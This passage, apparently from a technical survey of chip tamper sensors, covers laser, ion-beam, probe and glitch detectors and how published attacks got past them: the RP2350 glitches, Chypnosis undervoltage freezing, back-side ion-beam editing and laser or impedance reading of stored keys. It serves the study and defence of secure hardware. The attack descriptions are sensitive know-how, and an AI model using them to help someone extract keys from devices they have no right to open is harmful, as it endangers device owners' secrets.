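Matsuda, Fujii and colleagues use a sensor that directly detects the abnormal current a laser causes in the bulk, the silicon in which the transistors sit. The sensor takes up 286 *F*² per cell, where *F* is the feature size of the process, which would be about 1.2 square micrometres at 65 nanometres. They spread it across a whole encryption core and report 100% coverage. When the sensor detects a laser, an eraser keeps the faulty ciphertext from leaving the chip.

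Other sensors detect the laser by its effect on the speed of the circuit. A ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of inverters, gates that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. The loop never settles, and with *N* inverters that each take a time *t*, it oscillates at the frequency

*f* = 1 / (2*Nt*).

The current from a laser pulse lowers the supply voltage nearby, which lengthens *t*. Heat usually lengthens *t* too. He, Breier and colleagues (2016), in *Ring Oscillator under Laser*, explored connecting such an oscillator to a phase-locked loop, a circuit that keeps its own oscillation in step with an incoming one. If a laser suddenly changes the oscillator's frequency, the loop falls out of step, which serves as the alarm.

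In tests, a sensor of this type detected 92.8% of laser injections, while 0.94% got through undetected. The rest presumably had no effect. The sensor also detected every fault caused by electromagnetic pulses. If an alarm erased the key, an attacker would have about a 1% chance of getting a laser pulse through undetected before the first alarm. But if the alarm only reset the chip, the attacker could keep trying and would need about a hundred laser pulses on average.

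These estimates assume that the attacker aims at random. *Writing a Good Security Paper for ISSCC (2025)*, a guide for authors at a chip-design conference, recommends testing a sensor over the whole range of attack settings, such as the laser's position, or against an attacker who knows the design and tries to evade it. A sensor with a good average detection rate can still miss almost every attack at one spot, and an attacker who finds that spot will aim there every time.

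A time-to-digital converter measures the same kind of delay without a loop. At each clock tick, a signal enters a long chain of gates, and the circuit records how many gates it has passed by the next tick. If the signal normally passes 100 gates and every gate becomes 5% slower, it passes 95. A laser pulse lowers the supply voltage beyond the spot it hits, so the converter can detect a pulse that hits a different part of the circuit. Designers also use these converters to detect voltage and clock glitches.

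A laser can also read a chip because the transistors alter the light they reflect, as *Chypnosis* (2025) explains. The beam doesn't need to cause a fault, so it may hardly affect the supply voltage, but it warms the transistors it scans. Delay sensors can detect this heating if they are close enough. The heating is more local than a voltage drop, so the designer probably needs more sensors to cover the same area. Steady laser light can also shift a sensor's delay, so an attacker might be able to use a second laser to keep the sensor's reading within the normal range.

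### Charge from an ion beam

None of these sensors works while the chip is off, which is when attackers usually edit it. Helfmeier, Boit and Kerst proposed one that does in 2012. Ions are charged, so a focused ion beam changes the charge on the chip's surface even when the operator is only using it to find the right position. Wang, Shi and colleagues describe how a sensor on the chip can collect this charge and store it until the chip next has power. The chip can then read the sensor and respond before it uses any secrets.

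The sensors can be widely spaced and still cover a large part of the chip, and their only overhead is the area they take up. Unlike a mesh, they record the use of the beam rather than the damage it does, so they could reveal an edit even if the attacker repaired every wire.

The main difficulty is sensitivity. The beam is very weak during navigation, so the sensor has to respond to a small charge without reacting to ordinary handling or static electricity. Wang, Shi and colleagues note that the sensor's resistance to noise and to changes in temperature and voltage had not been well examined.

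They also point out that the attacker may be able to restore the original charge before switching the chip on. The delay between the attack and the alarm gives the attacker time to do this. The attacker could also use the ion beam to cut the sensor's output during the same session. A self-test at start-up would make cutting the output harder, but it wouldn't bring back a charge that the attacker had already removed.

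### The load of a probe

After exposing a wire, the attacker still has to connect a probe to it. The probe adds a tiny capacitance, in the range of femtofarads (10⁻¹⁵ farads). The wire's driver has to charge and discharge this capacitance each time the signal changes, which delays the signal. *Invasive Attacks*, a research page from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), argues for cheap ways to detect this delay because second-hand equipment has put microprobing within reach of individuals.

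Manich, Wamser and Sigl (2012), in *Detection of probing attempts in secure ICs*, proposed the probe attempt detector. It sends the same oscillating signal down several bus lines at once and compares the arrival times:

1. XOR gates produce a pulse whenever one line changes before another. The longer the delay between them, the longer the pulse.
2. Each pulse drains some charge from a capacitor that was full at the start of the test.
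3. If the capacitor's voltage falls below a set level too early, the detector raises the alarm.

Temperature and supply voltage affect all the lines in much the same way, so comparing the lines removes much of the error that affects a passive shield. In simulations, the detector remained stable over a range of temperatures and voltages. Its main drawback is the capacitor, which takes up space and has to be recharged for each test.

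In *The Low Area Probing Detector as a Countermeasure Against Invasive Attacks*, Weiner, Manich and colleagues replaced the capacitor with a race between two lines. In the first round, the circuit delays the second line by a fixed time *t*<sub>D</sub>, so the first line should win. In the second round, it delays the first line instead, so the second should win. If one line wins both rounds, something has slowed the other by more than *t*<sub>D</sub>.

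For small loads, a probe with capacitance *C* slows the line by about *γC*, where *γ* depends on the transistors. The detector therefore raises the alarm when

*C* > *t*<sub>D</sub> / *γ*.

A shorter *t*<sub>D</sub> makes the sensor more sensitive. In simulations of a 65-nanometre process with bus lines about 1.3 millimetres long, the smallest detectable capacitance was 10.3 femtofarads when two inverters supplied the delay and 23.4 femtofarads when four did.

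False alarms make the more sensitive version, with two inverters, less useful. Transistors vary slightly in manufacturing, and when Weiner and colleagues simulated 2,000 chips with random variations, some with this version raised the alarm without any probe. None with the four-inverter version did. Both versions had a range of capacitance, about 25 femtofarads wide, in which some chips detected the probe and others didn't.

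The best commercial probes add about 40 femtofarads. One model adds as little as 20 for slow signals, but 60 for signals as fast as those on the simulated bus. Weiner and colleagues tested the four-inverter version at temperatures from 0 to 85 °C, with the supply voltage up to 10% too high or too low, and with fast and slow transistors. In the worst case, it could miss a 40-femtofarad probe. After they resized the transistors in one stage, the range of uncertain results shrank from 34.2 to 27.4 femtofarads, and the worst-case limit for reliable detection fell to just below 40, which leaves almost no margin if someone builds a better probe.

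*A calibratable detector for invasive attacks* (Weiner, Wieser and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that reduces this problem by compensating for manufacturing differences and slightly unequal lines. It detects 23 femtofarads or less, depending on how the designer uses it, which covers every commercial probe the researchers knew of.

False alarms are more likely on a wide bus because it has more detectors. The simulations of the low-area detector could only establish error rates down to about 1%. If each detector had a 1% chance of being prone to false alarms, a bus with 31 detectors would have at least one faulty detector on about 27% of chips. Using five copies of each detector and taking a majority vote would reduce this to about 0.03%. The vote doesn't help against errors caused by temperature or supply voltage, because these affect all five copies together.

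Weiner, Manich and colleagues found that, even with five copies, the detector needs about a tenth of the area of the earlier detector and less than a hundredth of the area of the cipher-based shield that Cioranesco and colleagues designed in the same process. It also completes a test 25 to 50 times as fast as the earlier detector.

The low-area detector also works against probes from the back, because a probe on either side adds capacitance that slows the wire. Shielding both sides with wires has a higher overhead. In *iPROBE V2*, Gao, Wang and colleagues put internal shields above and below the secret wires of an AES unit, which raised its power consumption by 7% and its wiring by 24%. The shields still left some of the wires exposed on both sides.

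An attacker would have to put the same load on every protected line to defeat the comparison. Weiner, Manich and colleagues consider this impractical because there is little room for probes around a chip, and each added probe makes the set-up more fragile. Tarnovsky used only two probes in his attack on the Infineon chip, even though this gave him more work afterwards.

But the detector tests the bus only before a sensitive operation, so it would miss a probe that the attacker connects after the test. The design also relies on the chip's firmware to evaluate the result and choose the response, and Kömmerling and Kuhn had criticised the same reliance on software in early meshes. Weiner and colleagues recommend protecting the firmware against faults, but connecting the detector directly to the reset circuit would be safer.

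An attacker can also read a wire without touching it. Kömmerling and Kuhn describe electron-beam testers, which determine a wire's voltage from the electrons a beam knocks out of its surface. In 1999, these could follow a single line in a 3.5-megahertz smartcard in real time, but were too slow to record a whole bus at that speed. They were very convenient if the attacker could slow the clock below 100 kilohertz, which is one reason smartcards have low-frequency sensors.

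### Where the sensors leave gaps

| Sensor | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Photodiode | Light on a running chip | Work in the dark or with the power off |
| Heat-sink monitor | Missing cooling parts on a running chip | Attacks that leave the cooling in place |
| Laser detector | Current or heat from a laser | Probes, ion-beam edits and laser spots outside its range |
| Charge sensor | Use of an ion beam, even with the power off | Edits after which the attacker restores the charge |
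| Probe detector | Extra load on matched wires, from either side | Contactless reading, wires without a matching partner and probes connected after the test |

The charge sensor and the probe detector complement each other best, because the charge sensor covers editing done while the chip is off and the probe detector covers the later reading. An attacker who uses both an ion beam and a probe would have to defeat both sensors. However, the probe detector's published figures come from simulations, and neither sensor is much help if the attacker can cut its alarm wire.

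Each added sensor can also cause false alarms. The ISSCC guide warns that an attacker may trigger a sensor on purpose to disable a device. A flash of light or a laser pulse that resets a bank card is a nuisance, but one that makes a security module erase its keys could destroy data that the owner can't replace.

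## Voltage and clock sensors

Every part of a chip depends on its power supply and clock, so an attacker who disturbs either one can make the chip compute wrongly or stop, often without opening the package. Voltage and clock sensors detect these disturbances, but they help only if the chip can still respond.

### How a glitch changes a stored value

A digital chip works in steps, which its clock sets. Between steps, it holds its data in flip-flops, small storage cells that copy their input each time the clock signal rises. This moment is called a clock edge. The gates between the flip-flops then work out the next values, which have to arrive before the next edge. If the slowest path through the gates takes a time *L*, including the short time for which a flip-flop's input must be steady before the edge, the circuit works only if

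*L* ≤ *T*,

where *T* is the clock period.

At 150 megahertz, *T* is 6.67 nanoseconds. Suppose the slowest path takes 6 nanoseconds. A voltage glitch that lowers the supply voltage slows the gates and increases *L*. If the gates become 12% slower, the path takes 6.72 nanoseconds, so the new value arrives too late and the flip-flop may store the old one. A clock glitch can cause the same error by reducing *T*, for example to 5.9 nanoseconds.

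A path that takes 3 nanoseconds still finishes in time during both of these glitches, so a small glitch can corrupt a few values while the rest of the chip keeps working. If a wrong value makes the processor skip an instruction that was part of a password or signature check, the chip may carry on as if the check had passed. A stronger glitch crashes the chip. When IOActive tested thousands of glitches on one processor, the successful ones lay along the boundary between those that had no effect and those that caused a crash.

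### A sensor that fails first

A designer can detect both kinds of glitch with a test path that is slightly slower than any path in the real circuit. If the test path takes a time *D*, with

*L* < *D* < *T*,

a glitch that is strong enough to disturb the real circuit should disturb the test path too, and a comparison with a known correct value reveals the error. Nordic Semiconductor's microcontrollers follow this principle. According to Nordic Semiconductor's *Glitch detector*, the company tunes its detectors to trigger before the logic fails, so that the chip can react before a wrong value spreads.

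Other sensors measure the clock directly. Microchip's *Clock Glitch Monitor* describes a circuit that compares each clock period with the previous one and reports an error if the new one is much longer or shorter. It ignores small changes because circuit delays vary with temperature, voltage and manufacturing. A monitor that only compares neighbouring periods could miss a clock that changes gradually, so a chip also needs a sensor with fixed limits, such as the low-frequency detector that Kömmerling and Kuhn designed.

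### The detectors in the RP2350

The best public measurements of glitch detectors come from the RP2350, the microcontroller whose debug port Plin later reopened with a laser. Raspberry Pi released the chip in August 2024 with four identical detectors, placed far apart in the area powered by the processor's core supply.

Each detector contains two storage cells that should always hold the same value, and an XOR gate that raises an alarm if they differ. A glitch that changes only one cell triggers the detector immediately. If a glitch changes both, the cells disagree at the next clock edge, because the designers delayed the feedback signal that gives one of them its next value.

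The delay also makes the detector sensitive to timing. If the voltage drops or the clock edge comes early, the delayed signal misses the edge. *RP2350 as a controlled glitching platform*, which quotes the chip's datasheet, lists four possible delays, from 75% to 120% of the shortest clock period, with longer delays making the detector more sensitive. At 150 megahertz, the delays would be 5, 6, 7 and 8 nanoseconds. The last two are longer than the clock period and would trigger the alarm constantly, so the percentages presumably describe a chip under its slowest operating conditions.

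IOActive tested the detectors at all four sensitivity levels by briefly shorting the core supply to ground while the processor ran a counting loop. An attempt succeeded if the count came out wrong and no detector triggered. The table shows the highest success rate at each level.

| Sensitivity level | Detectors triggered | Undetected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | None | Almost 14% |
| 1 | None | About the same as level 0 |
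| 2 | Often one, two or three | Nearly 7% |
| 3 (highest) | Almost always all four | About 1 in 625,000 |

The first two levels gave no protection. Level 2 only halved the success rate, but level 3 reduced it by a further factor of about 44,000. A likely explanation is that at the lower levels, the test path was still faster than the processor's slowest paths, so the processor failed first.

IOActive could make about 30 attempts per second, so at level 3 a success took just under six hours on average. A 95% chance of at least one success would take about 17 hours. The attacker can keep trying because the alarm only resets the chip.

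These were ideal conditions for an attacker. IOActive controlled the program, had a reliable signal for timing the glitch, and could restart the chip quickly. The loop also ran the vulnerable instruction every few clock cycles, whereas a real program might check a signature only once each time it starts. IOActive estimates that an attack on a real product could take several months with this technique alone.

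Software can make the attack harder by repeating important checks. If an attacker needed two undetected glitches in the same run, and each independently had a 1 in 625,000 chance of success, both would succeed about once in 390 billion attempts. At 30 attempts per second, that would take more than 400 years. But the glitches may not be independent, because one that goes undetected once is likely to go undetected again.

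### What the detectors missed

Two security firms tested the RP2350 for months before its release. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the company then offered $10,000 to the first person who could read a secret from the chip's antifuse memory. Nobody managed it within a month, so Raspberry Pi extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and doubled the prize. It received four valid entries and paid the full $20,000 for each. Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired to evaluate the chip, found a fifth attack.

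Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Security through Transparency*, a conference paper with the same title, describe all five.

| Attack | Why the detectors didn't stop it | In the A4 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage drop on the fuse memory's supply | They don't monitor this supply | Fixed |
| Voltage glitch in the USB bootloader | They were calibrated for a faster clock | Fixed |
| Laser pulse through the back of the die | The fault was too localised | Fixed |
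| Two electromagnetic pulses | The faults were too localised | Fixed |
| Ion-beam imaging of the fuse memory | The attack involves no glitch | Not fixed |

The fuse memory, which holds the chip's keys and security settings, has its own supply pin. To detect power faults, the chip reads a known guard value close to each important setting, since a fault should corrupt both. But when the supply drops, the memory can keep returning the last value it read. Cullen dropped the supply just after a guard read, so the chip loaded the guard value in place of its settings, which happened to switch debugging back on. One of the words Cullen replaced also holds the settings that arm the glitch detectors, so even a detector on the fuse memory's supply would have depended on memory the attacker could falsify.

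Muench did glitch a supply that affects the processor, but did so while the USB bootloader was running. Muench and colleagues found that the detectors were calibrated for a 150-megahertz clock, while the bootloader uses a slower one, which gives the delayed signal in the detector more time to arrive. At half the clock speed, for example, an 8-nanosecond delay could grow by two thirds before the detector triggered. The slower clock also gives the processor more time, so this doesn't fully explain why the processor failed first.

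The laser and the electromagnetic pulses affected only a small part of the chip, and the detectors measure conditions at just four places. More detectors would leave smaller gaps, but it is hard to predict where they should go. Dana, Monfared and colleagues (2026) found in *GlitchSnipe* that even minor changes in a circuit's placement can make it much more or less vulnerable to localised voltage attacks.

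No glitch detector could have stopped the ion-beam attack. IOActive used the same effect as Walker, who matched up mesh wires by watching which ones turned dark in the beam's image. In the RP2350's memory, the image shows only whether a pair of neighbouring bits contains a 1. In a quarter of random pairs, both bits are 0 and the image reveals them, but each of the other pairs has three possible values. A random 128-bit key stored in 64 such pairs would still have about 76 bits of uncertainty on average. Raspberry Pi thinks an attacker may be able to separate the two bits in each pair with circuit edits.

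Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) says the attack takes several days per chip and that a machine and operator cost $400 to $600 an hour. At that rate, three eight-hour days would cost $9,600 to $14,400. As a defence, Raspberry Pi suggests storing each bit as a pair of opposite bits. Every pair then contains exactly one 1, so all pairs look the same in the image.

Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announced a revised chip in 2025. The chip has a new start-up program and new circuitry around the fuse memory, which the company could add by changing only the metal layers. None of the listed security fixes changes the glitch detectors. Raspberry Pi had already lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work, how expensive laser attacks are, and how hard it is to cause several faults reliably.

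### Freezing the chip before it can respond

In a glitch attack, the voltage returns to normal and the chip continues running. In *Chypnosis*, the attackers keep the voltage low, so the chip stops with its secrets still in its flip-flops. They can then read the secrets with methods that need a value to stay constant, such as laser imaging.

This works because a flip-flop needs less voltage to keep a value than the surrounding gates need to change it. Between these two levels, the clock stops but the data remains. If the voltage drops further, the data is lost. The researchers confirmed that the clock had stopped by checking the chip through its back. A ring oscillator glowed faintly at normal voltage and stopped glowing when they lowered the voltage.

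They tested 28-nanometre FPGAs from AMD and Microchip. On one of the AMD chips, they installed a published clock sensor that some of them had helped to design. The sensor sends the clock signal through a chain of delays and compares the signal at several points. While the clock is running, some points are high and others low. If all the points are equal, the clock has stopped, and the sensor raises an alarm. The circuit should then overwrite the secret with random bits.

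At normal voltage, the sensor and the overwriting both worked. When the researchers stopped the clock by lowering the voltage, the sensor still raised the alarm, but the chip didn't overwrite the secret because overwriting a flip-flop takes a clock edge, which the chip could no longer deliver. A second version, which detected the stopped clock with a phase-locked loop, failed in the same way.

The manufacturers' voltage sensors should have triggered an alarm while the voltage was still falling, but whether they did depended on how fast it fell.

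| Sensor | Slow drop | Fast drop |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Kintex-7 voltage converter | 400 milliseconds: alarm | 80 microseconds: no alarm |
| Microchip PolarFire SoC tamper module | 61.6 milliseconds: alarm | 430 nanoseconds: no alarm |

AMD's sensor converts the voltage to a number and compares it with a limit. It raises no alarm if, before the next conversion finishes, the voltage falls from this limit to the level at which the chip freezes. The converter is specified for a million samples per second, so it should have had time for up to 80 samples during the fast drop. The researchers suspect that each result takes several steps to produce, and that the registers controlling the converter had stopped before those steps were finished. The first version of *Chypnosis* gave the slow drop as 400 microseconds rather than 400 milliseconds, which would greatly narrow the range for the sensor's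 speed limit.

On the Microchip device, the attack worked more often when the clock was slow, which suggests that a faster sensor would help. The chip can erase itself when the tamper module detects low voltage. The researchers turned this response on, but the chip erased nothing after the fast voltage drop.

They also attacked an FPGA version of OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust whose alert handler can start a response within four clock cycles, or about 167 nanoseconds at its default 24 megahertz. The 80-microsecond drop still worked, although it was nearly 500 times slower than that. OpenTitan was relying on AMD's voltage converter, so the result is probably better evidence about the converter than about the alert handler. The researchers calculate that a drop faster than 167 nanoseconds would outpace the handler even with an ideal sensor.

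It is less clear how far the attack extends beyond FPGAs. The AMD and Microchip voltage sensors are fixed circuits, like those in an ordinary chip, but the researchers froze only FPGAs. They note that FPGAs have more capacitance, which may make them more vulnerable. The attacker also needs control of the core supply, and on the Microchip board the researchers had to remove most of the capacitors that steady it. They read single register bits and one byte of an AES key, but not a complete key. In principle, an attacker could repeat the process for the other bytes, since the data remains as long as the voltage is held.

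### Clearing data without a clock

The first version of the paper, from April 2025, suggested three kinds of protection. Special latches, which nobody had yet manufactured, could detect the attack and destroy their contents without needing a clock. The designer could bury the supply wires in the board's inner layers, where an attacker would have to drill to reach them. A tamper-detecting enclosure could keep the attacker away from the board.

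The later version, accepted for a 2026 conference, adds a solution that the researchers built and tested. Many flip-flops have an asynchronous reset, an input that forces them to 0 without a clock edge. The researchers found that this input still worked at the reduced voltage, so they connected the clock sensor's alarm to it.

A plain reset would leak the number of 1s through the power consumed, because only the flip-flops that hold a 1 change. The researchers therefore store each secret bit in two flip-flops, one of which resets to 0 and the other to 1. A random choice determines which flip-flop holds the bit and which holds its opposite. When the alarm goes off, either both flip-flops change or neither does, depending on both the secret bit and the random choice, so the power consumed no longer reveals the number of 1s.

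The table shows the overhead for a small AES unit on an AMD chip.

| Version | Power | Maximum clock speed | Logic cells | Flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 116 mW | 196.9 MHz | 1,387 | 535 |
| Original clock sensor | 138 mW | 166.4 MHz | 4,079 | 1,163 |
| With asynchronous reset | 143 mW | 150.9 MHz | 4,075 | 1,294 |

Most of the overhead comes from the original sensor and its overwriting circuitry. The new version uses 4% more power than the original and is 9% slower. It uses almost three times as many logic cells as the unprotected unit and is nearly a quarter slower. A large chip would need this protection only for the registers that hold secrets.

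The new version stopped the attack on both manufacturers' chips. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* recommends the same approach, but AMD says it has not confirmed that the approach works. AMD believes its Artix-7 and Kintex-7 chips are affected, and in December 2025 it was still investigating twelve other product lines. Microchip's *PSIRT-118* (2025) confirms that the PolarFire SoC is affected and gives the same advice. Both companies' customers have to add the protection to their own designs.

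### Sensitivity and false alarms

A more sensitive detector misses fewer glitches but is more likely to mistake normal conditions for an attack. Heat, ageing and sudden changes in the processor's workload can all slow a circuit down. If normal conditions can slow it by a fraction *v*, the test path must satisfy

*L* < *D* < *T* / (1 + *v*).

With a clock period of 6.67 nanoseconds and a normal slowdown of up to 10%, *D* has to stay below about 6.06 nanoseconds. If the slowest path in the processor takes 5 nanoseconds, the designer has a margin of more than a nanosecond. If it takes 6, there is almost no margin, and small manufacturing differences could make the detector too sensitive or useless. A chip that runs close to its maximum speed is therefore harder to protect this way, unless the designer slows the clock.

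The detector also needs an extremely low false-alarm rate, because it makes a comparison in every clock cycle. At 150 megahertz, that is about 4.7 quadrillion comparisons a year. Even one false alarm per chip every ten years would mean about 1,000 a year across 10,000 chips. IOActive measured how many glitches the RP2350's detectors missed, but not how often they would trigger in normal use, so its results don't show how many unnecessary resets the highest setting would cause.

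Designers can make false alarms less harmful by checking an alarm before acting on it. OpenTitan normally lets its software handle an alert before the hardware takes stronger measures. *Chypnosis* puts this delay at hundreds of microseconds, longer than the 80-microsecond voltage drop that froze the chip, so the researchers set OpenTitan to respond immediately for their test. The PolarFire's tamper module can similarly be set either to erase immediately or to wait 1,000 clock cycles.

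Responding immediately is safer if the chip clears only its working registers. After a restart, the chip can reload the keys they held from permanent memory, so a false alarm causes only a short interruption. The permanent copy of the keys then needs its own protection against attacks while the chip is switched off.

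## Attacks that do not pass through the mesh

A mesh covers only the front of the die, so an attacker can avoid it by coming from the back. From that side, the attacker reaches the transistors first and then the lowest wires, and does not need to go as far as the mesh. They can dig down to these parts with an ion beam, or read stored bits from reflected laser light or radio signals without digging.

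### Editing a chip from the back

In his December 2013 talk *Security of the IC Backside*, Nedospasov explained why his research group in Berlin had turned to the back of the chip. A modern processor has so many layers of wiring that an attacker working from the front would spend too much time moving signals out of the way.

An attacker working from the back has to remove about 300 micrometres of material instead of 10, but nearly all of it is plain silicon with nothing in it to damage. According to a transcript from CCC, the German hacker association that hosted the talk, most chips still work at a thickness of 10 micrometres. They may run warmer, because the silicon helps carry heat away.

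The attack has four stages:

1. A polishing machine grinds away the back until 25 to 30 micrometres of silicon remain. This takes a few hours and no corrosive chemicals.
2. An infrared camera in the ion-beam machine shows the transistors through the thin silicon. The picture is blurry, so the attacker compares the spacing of the visible shapes with a sharper image of the same type of chip.
3. The ion beam digs a wide trench towards the transistors, then a small hole between them to the target wire.
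4. The attacker cuts the wire, or fills the hole with metal and places a probe on it.

The geometry is similar to a bypass attack, except that the hole has to fit between transistors instead of mesh wires. If the target wire is 1 micrometre beyond the transistors and the aspect ratio is 10, the hole is 0.1 micrometres wide where it passes between them. The lowest wires are therefore the easiest to reach from the back, although they are the hardest to reach from the front. Moving secret wires into the lowest layers to hide them under a shield makes them easier to attack from the back.

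### The 2013 attack

Helfmeier, Nedospasov and colleagues (2013) presented this kind of attack at a computer security conference in *Breaking and entering through the silicon*. Tarnovsky, who had opened the Infineon chip from the front, co-wrote the paper, along with Krissler, Boit and Seifert. According to iTnews' *Ion beam used to wiretap secure chips*, the team read data from a low-security Atmel chip that was common in TiVo video recorders. They thinned the silicon to 30 micrometres, dug trenches with an ion beam and inserted probes. The article says the trenches were 2 micrometres deep, which would not get through 30 micrometres of silicon, so the figure is probably the depth of the final holes or the width of the trenches.

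Nedospasov's talk describes an edit in which the group got past the transistors and the two lowest metal layers to reach a wire in metal 3. They accidentally shorted two wires, but separated and reconnected them with the same machine. On an ATmega microcontroller, also made by Atmel, they set and cleared security fuses by connecting or cutting wires. The ion-beam image showed the state of each fuse, because stored charge changes how bright the fuse looks.

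iTnews gives no price for the attack, only the researchers' view that it was realistic for well-funded laboratories alone. For machine time, IOActive (2025) quotes the University of Washington's rates as $200 an hour for an ion-beam machine and $165 for staff.

Practice probably costs more than the attack itself. Nedospasov said that Tarnovsky ruined about 80 Infineon chips before his first success, spending an average of six hours on each. At the Washington rates, those 480 hours would cost about $175,000, not far below the $200,000 that Redmondmag reported for the whole project. The count is second-hand, but it falls within the range of 30 to 99 chips assumed earlier in scoring the attack.

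The 2013 experiment is good evidence that attackers can probe a working chip from the back, but it did not test the other defences of a high-security chip, such as sensors or encrypted processing. The researchers thought that attacking the most secure chips would require more expensive equipment. Nedospasov said they had attacked five- to ten-year-old chips with a ten-year-old ion-beam machine, and he expected a new machine to work on newer chips.

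### Probing smaller transistors

In 2019, Covic, Shi and colleagues calculated in *Contact-to-Silicide Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits and Countermeasures* whether back-side probing would still work on much smaller transistors. They assumed the attacker aims for the silicide, a conductive layer on the two ends of each transistor. The silicide is a larger target than a wire, and the hole to reach it passes only through silicon, so the attacker doesn't have to line the hole with insulation.

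In their model, the attacker thins the silicon to 100 nanometres and then digs a hole whose width at the surface is

*d* = *b* + 100 nm / *R*,

where *b* is the width at the bottom and *R* is the aspect ratio. To probe two neighbouring transistors at once, the attacker has to fit two holes side by side without joining them. The table compares the width of each hole with the space available.

| Process | Space for each hole | Hole at aspect ratio 5 | Hole at aspect ratio 10 |
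|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | 46 nm | 44 nm | 34 nm |
| 10 nm | 32 nm | 38 nm | 28 nm |
| 7 nm | 18 nm | 32 nm | 22 nm |

At 7 nanometres, the holes don't fit even at an aspect ratio of 10 if the transistors have a single fin (the ridge of silicon that carries the current), as the smallest ones do. If the transistors have two fins, the attacker can stagger the holes, and an aspect ratio of 8 is enough. The limit also doesn't apply if the attacker needs only one of the two signals. Smaller transistors therefore make the attack harder but don't rule it out. Covic and colleagues did not test this on a real chip.

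### Reading stored bits with a laser

Laser logic state imaging needs no hole. The attacker scans an infrared laser across the back of the die. Some of the light passes through the silicon, reflects from the transistors and comes out again. The electric field in a transistor slightly changes the reflected light.

To make this change visible, the attacker varies the supply voltage slightly at a fixed frequency. In a transistor that is on, the field follows the supply, so the reflected light varies at the same frequency, while the light from a transistor that is off hardly varies. The attacker then filters out variation at other frequencies to get an image in which the transistors that are on appear as bright spots.

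A memory cell contains two inverters, each with its output connected to the other's input. A stored 1 turns on one pair of transistors and a stored 0 turns on the other, so the two values produce different patterns of bright spots.

The attacker needs a view of the silicon, control of the supply voltage, and data that doesn't change during the scan. *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023) lists a stopped clock as a condition for reading logic states. *Chypnosis* stops the clock by lowering the voltage, while *Chypothermia* (Butler, 2026) cools the chip. Cooling also kept OpenTitan's alert handler from erasing its key. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to stop the clock, because some encryption units leave the key in their registers after they finish.

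*Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* shows that the attacker doesn't need a map of the chip either. The researchers stored known random keys in a chip, took an image for each key, and trained neural networks to predict the key bits from the images. The table shows their results, with costs based on renting a laser microscope and operator for $300 an hour.

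| Target | Process | Bits in each image | Time per image | Cost of training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller memory | 180 nm | 8,192 | 13 minutes | $6,500 to $52,000 |
| FPGA registers | 60 nm | 16 | 2 minutes 40 seconds | $667 |
| FPGA's battery-backed key memory | 20 nm | 288 | 2 minutes | $509 |

The higher cost for the microcontroller applies when the rest of its memory holds random data, which makes the key harder to find. Once the networks work, each further chip should need only one or a few images, at $65 per image for the microcontroller. The researchers expected differences between chips to matter little, but they tested the networks only on new images from the same chip.

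For the battery-backed memory, they used a related method called thermal laser stimulation. The laser warms a transistor, which creates a tiny voltage and increases the current the memory cell draws. The stored bit determines which transistors have this effect. The researchers did this with the chip's main power off, and they powered the key memory from their own equipment instead of the battery. A battery therefore protects the key from this method only if it also powers a sensor that detects the attack and a circuit that erases the key.

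Ordinary light sensors don't help much against thermal stimulation. The light it uses has too little energy to free electrons in silicon, so it heats the chip without producing a current in a photodiode. Rahman and colleagues recommend heat-sensitive ring oscillators instead.

Masking, a common defence against power measurements, is also weak against laser imaging. It splits each secret bit into random shares that reveal the bit only in combination, but a laser image can show all the shares at once. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues, 2020) used laser logic state imaging to question the theory behind masking. In preliminary tests for *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle*, a neural network learned to combine pairs of shares by itself, although on the microcontroller this worked for only some pairs.

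Newer chips are harder to read because their transistors are closer together. In the tests, the laser spot was about 1 micrometre wide and the smallest memory cell measured 2.5 by 1.9 micrometres. A special lens can improve the resolution to about 0.2 micrometres, which is enough for some optical probing of 10-nanometre chips. In 2021 it was still unknown whether an attacker could read memory cells smaller than the laser spot.

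*Chypnosis* reports that scanning one register bit on a 28-nanometre FPGA took about 35 minutes, once the bit had been located. Reading a 128-bit key one bit at a time would take about 75 hours and cost some $22,000 at the same rental rate. The chip would have to hold its data the whole time. An attacker could save time if several bits fit into one scan.

### Reading stored bits with radio signals

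Impedance analysis can work without opening the package. The attacker sends radio-frequency signals into the chip's power supply wiring and measures how much is reflected. Cetin and colleagues class impedance analysis and laser logic state imaging as "backscattered" attacks because both rely on a reflected signal.

The reflected share of the signal's voltage is

*Γ* = (*Z*<sub>chip</sub> − *Z*<sub>probe</sub>) / (*Z*<sub>chip</sub> + *Z*<sub>probe</sub>),

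where *Z* is the impedance, or opposition to an alternating current. If both impedances are 50 ohms, nothing comes back. If the chip's rises to 51 ohms, about 1% does. The bits in the registers slightly affect the chip's impedance, and different parts of the chip respond at different frequencies. By measuring many frequencies, the attacker can tell the effects of individual bits apart.

To read a register this way, the attacker needs access to the supply connections and has to keep the data constant. They also need a similar chip on which to learn what each bit looks like. *Chypnosis* took 20,000 measurements with known data before reading one byte of an AES key, which the chip had masked in three shares. It recovered every bit of all three shares and froze the chip only once, but had to average hundreds of measurements of the same state to reduce noise.

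Impedance can also reveal what a running chip is doing. Awal and Rahman (2023) used it to identify program instructions with 96.1% accuracy on a microcontroller and 92.6% on an FPGA (*Impedance Leakage Vulnerability and its Utilization in Reverse-engineering Embedded Software*).

*ShieldBypass* (Awal and Rahman, 2026) then tested whether a shield prevents such measurements. The shields were sheets of copper or layered metals that block radio emissions, not meshes that detect tampering. Awal and Rahman covered an FPGA and placed a probe outside the shield. They could no longer reliably distinguish three programs by listening for emissions alone. But when they sent in signals at frequencies that the shield blocked poorly, the reflections still differed between the programs.

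They extracted no keys, and the programs were easy to tell apart because one did nothing, one blinked a light and one ran heavy calculations. The experiment shows that a metal cover can let some frequencies through, but it did not test a monitored mesh. There is no obvious reason why such a mesh would react to a reflected signal, since the attacker damages nothing.

### Protecting the back

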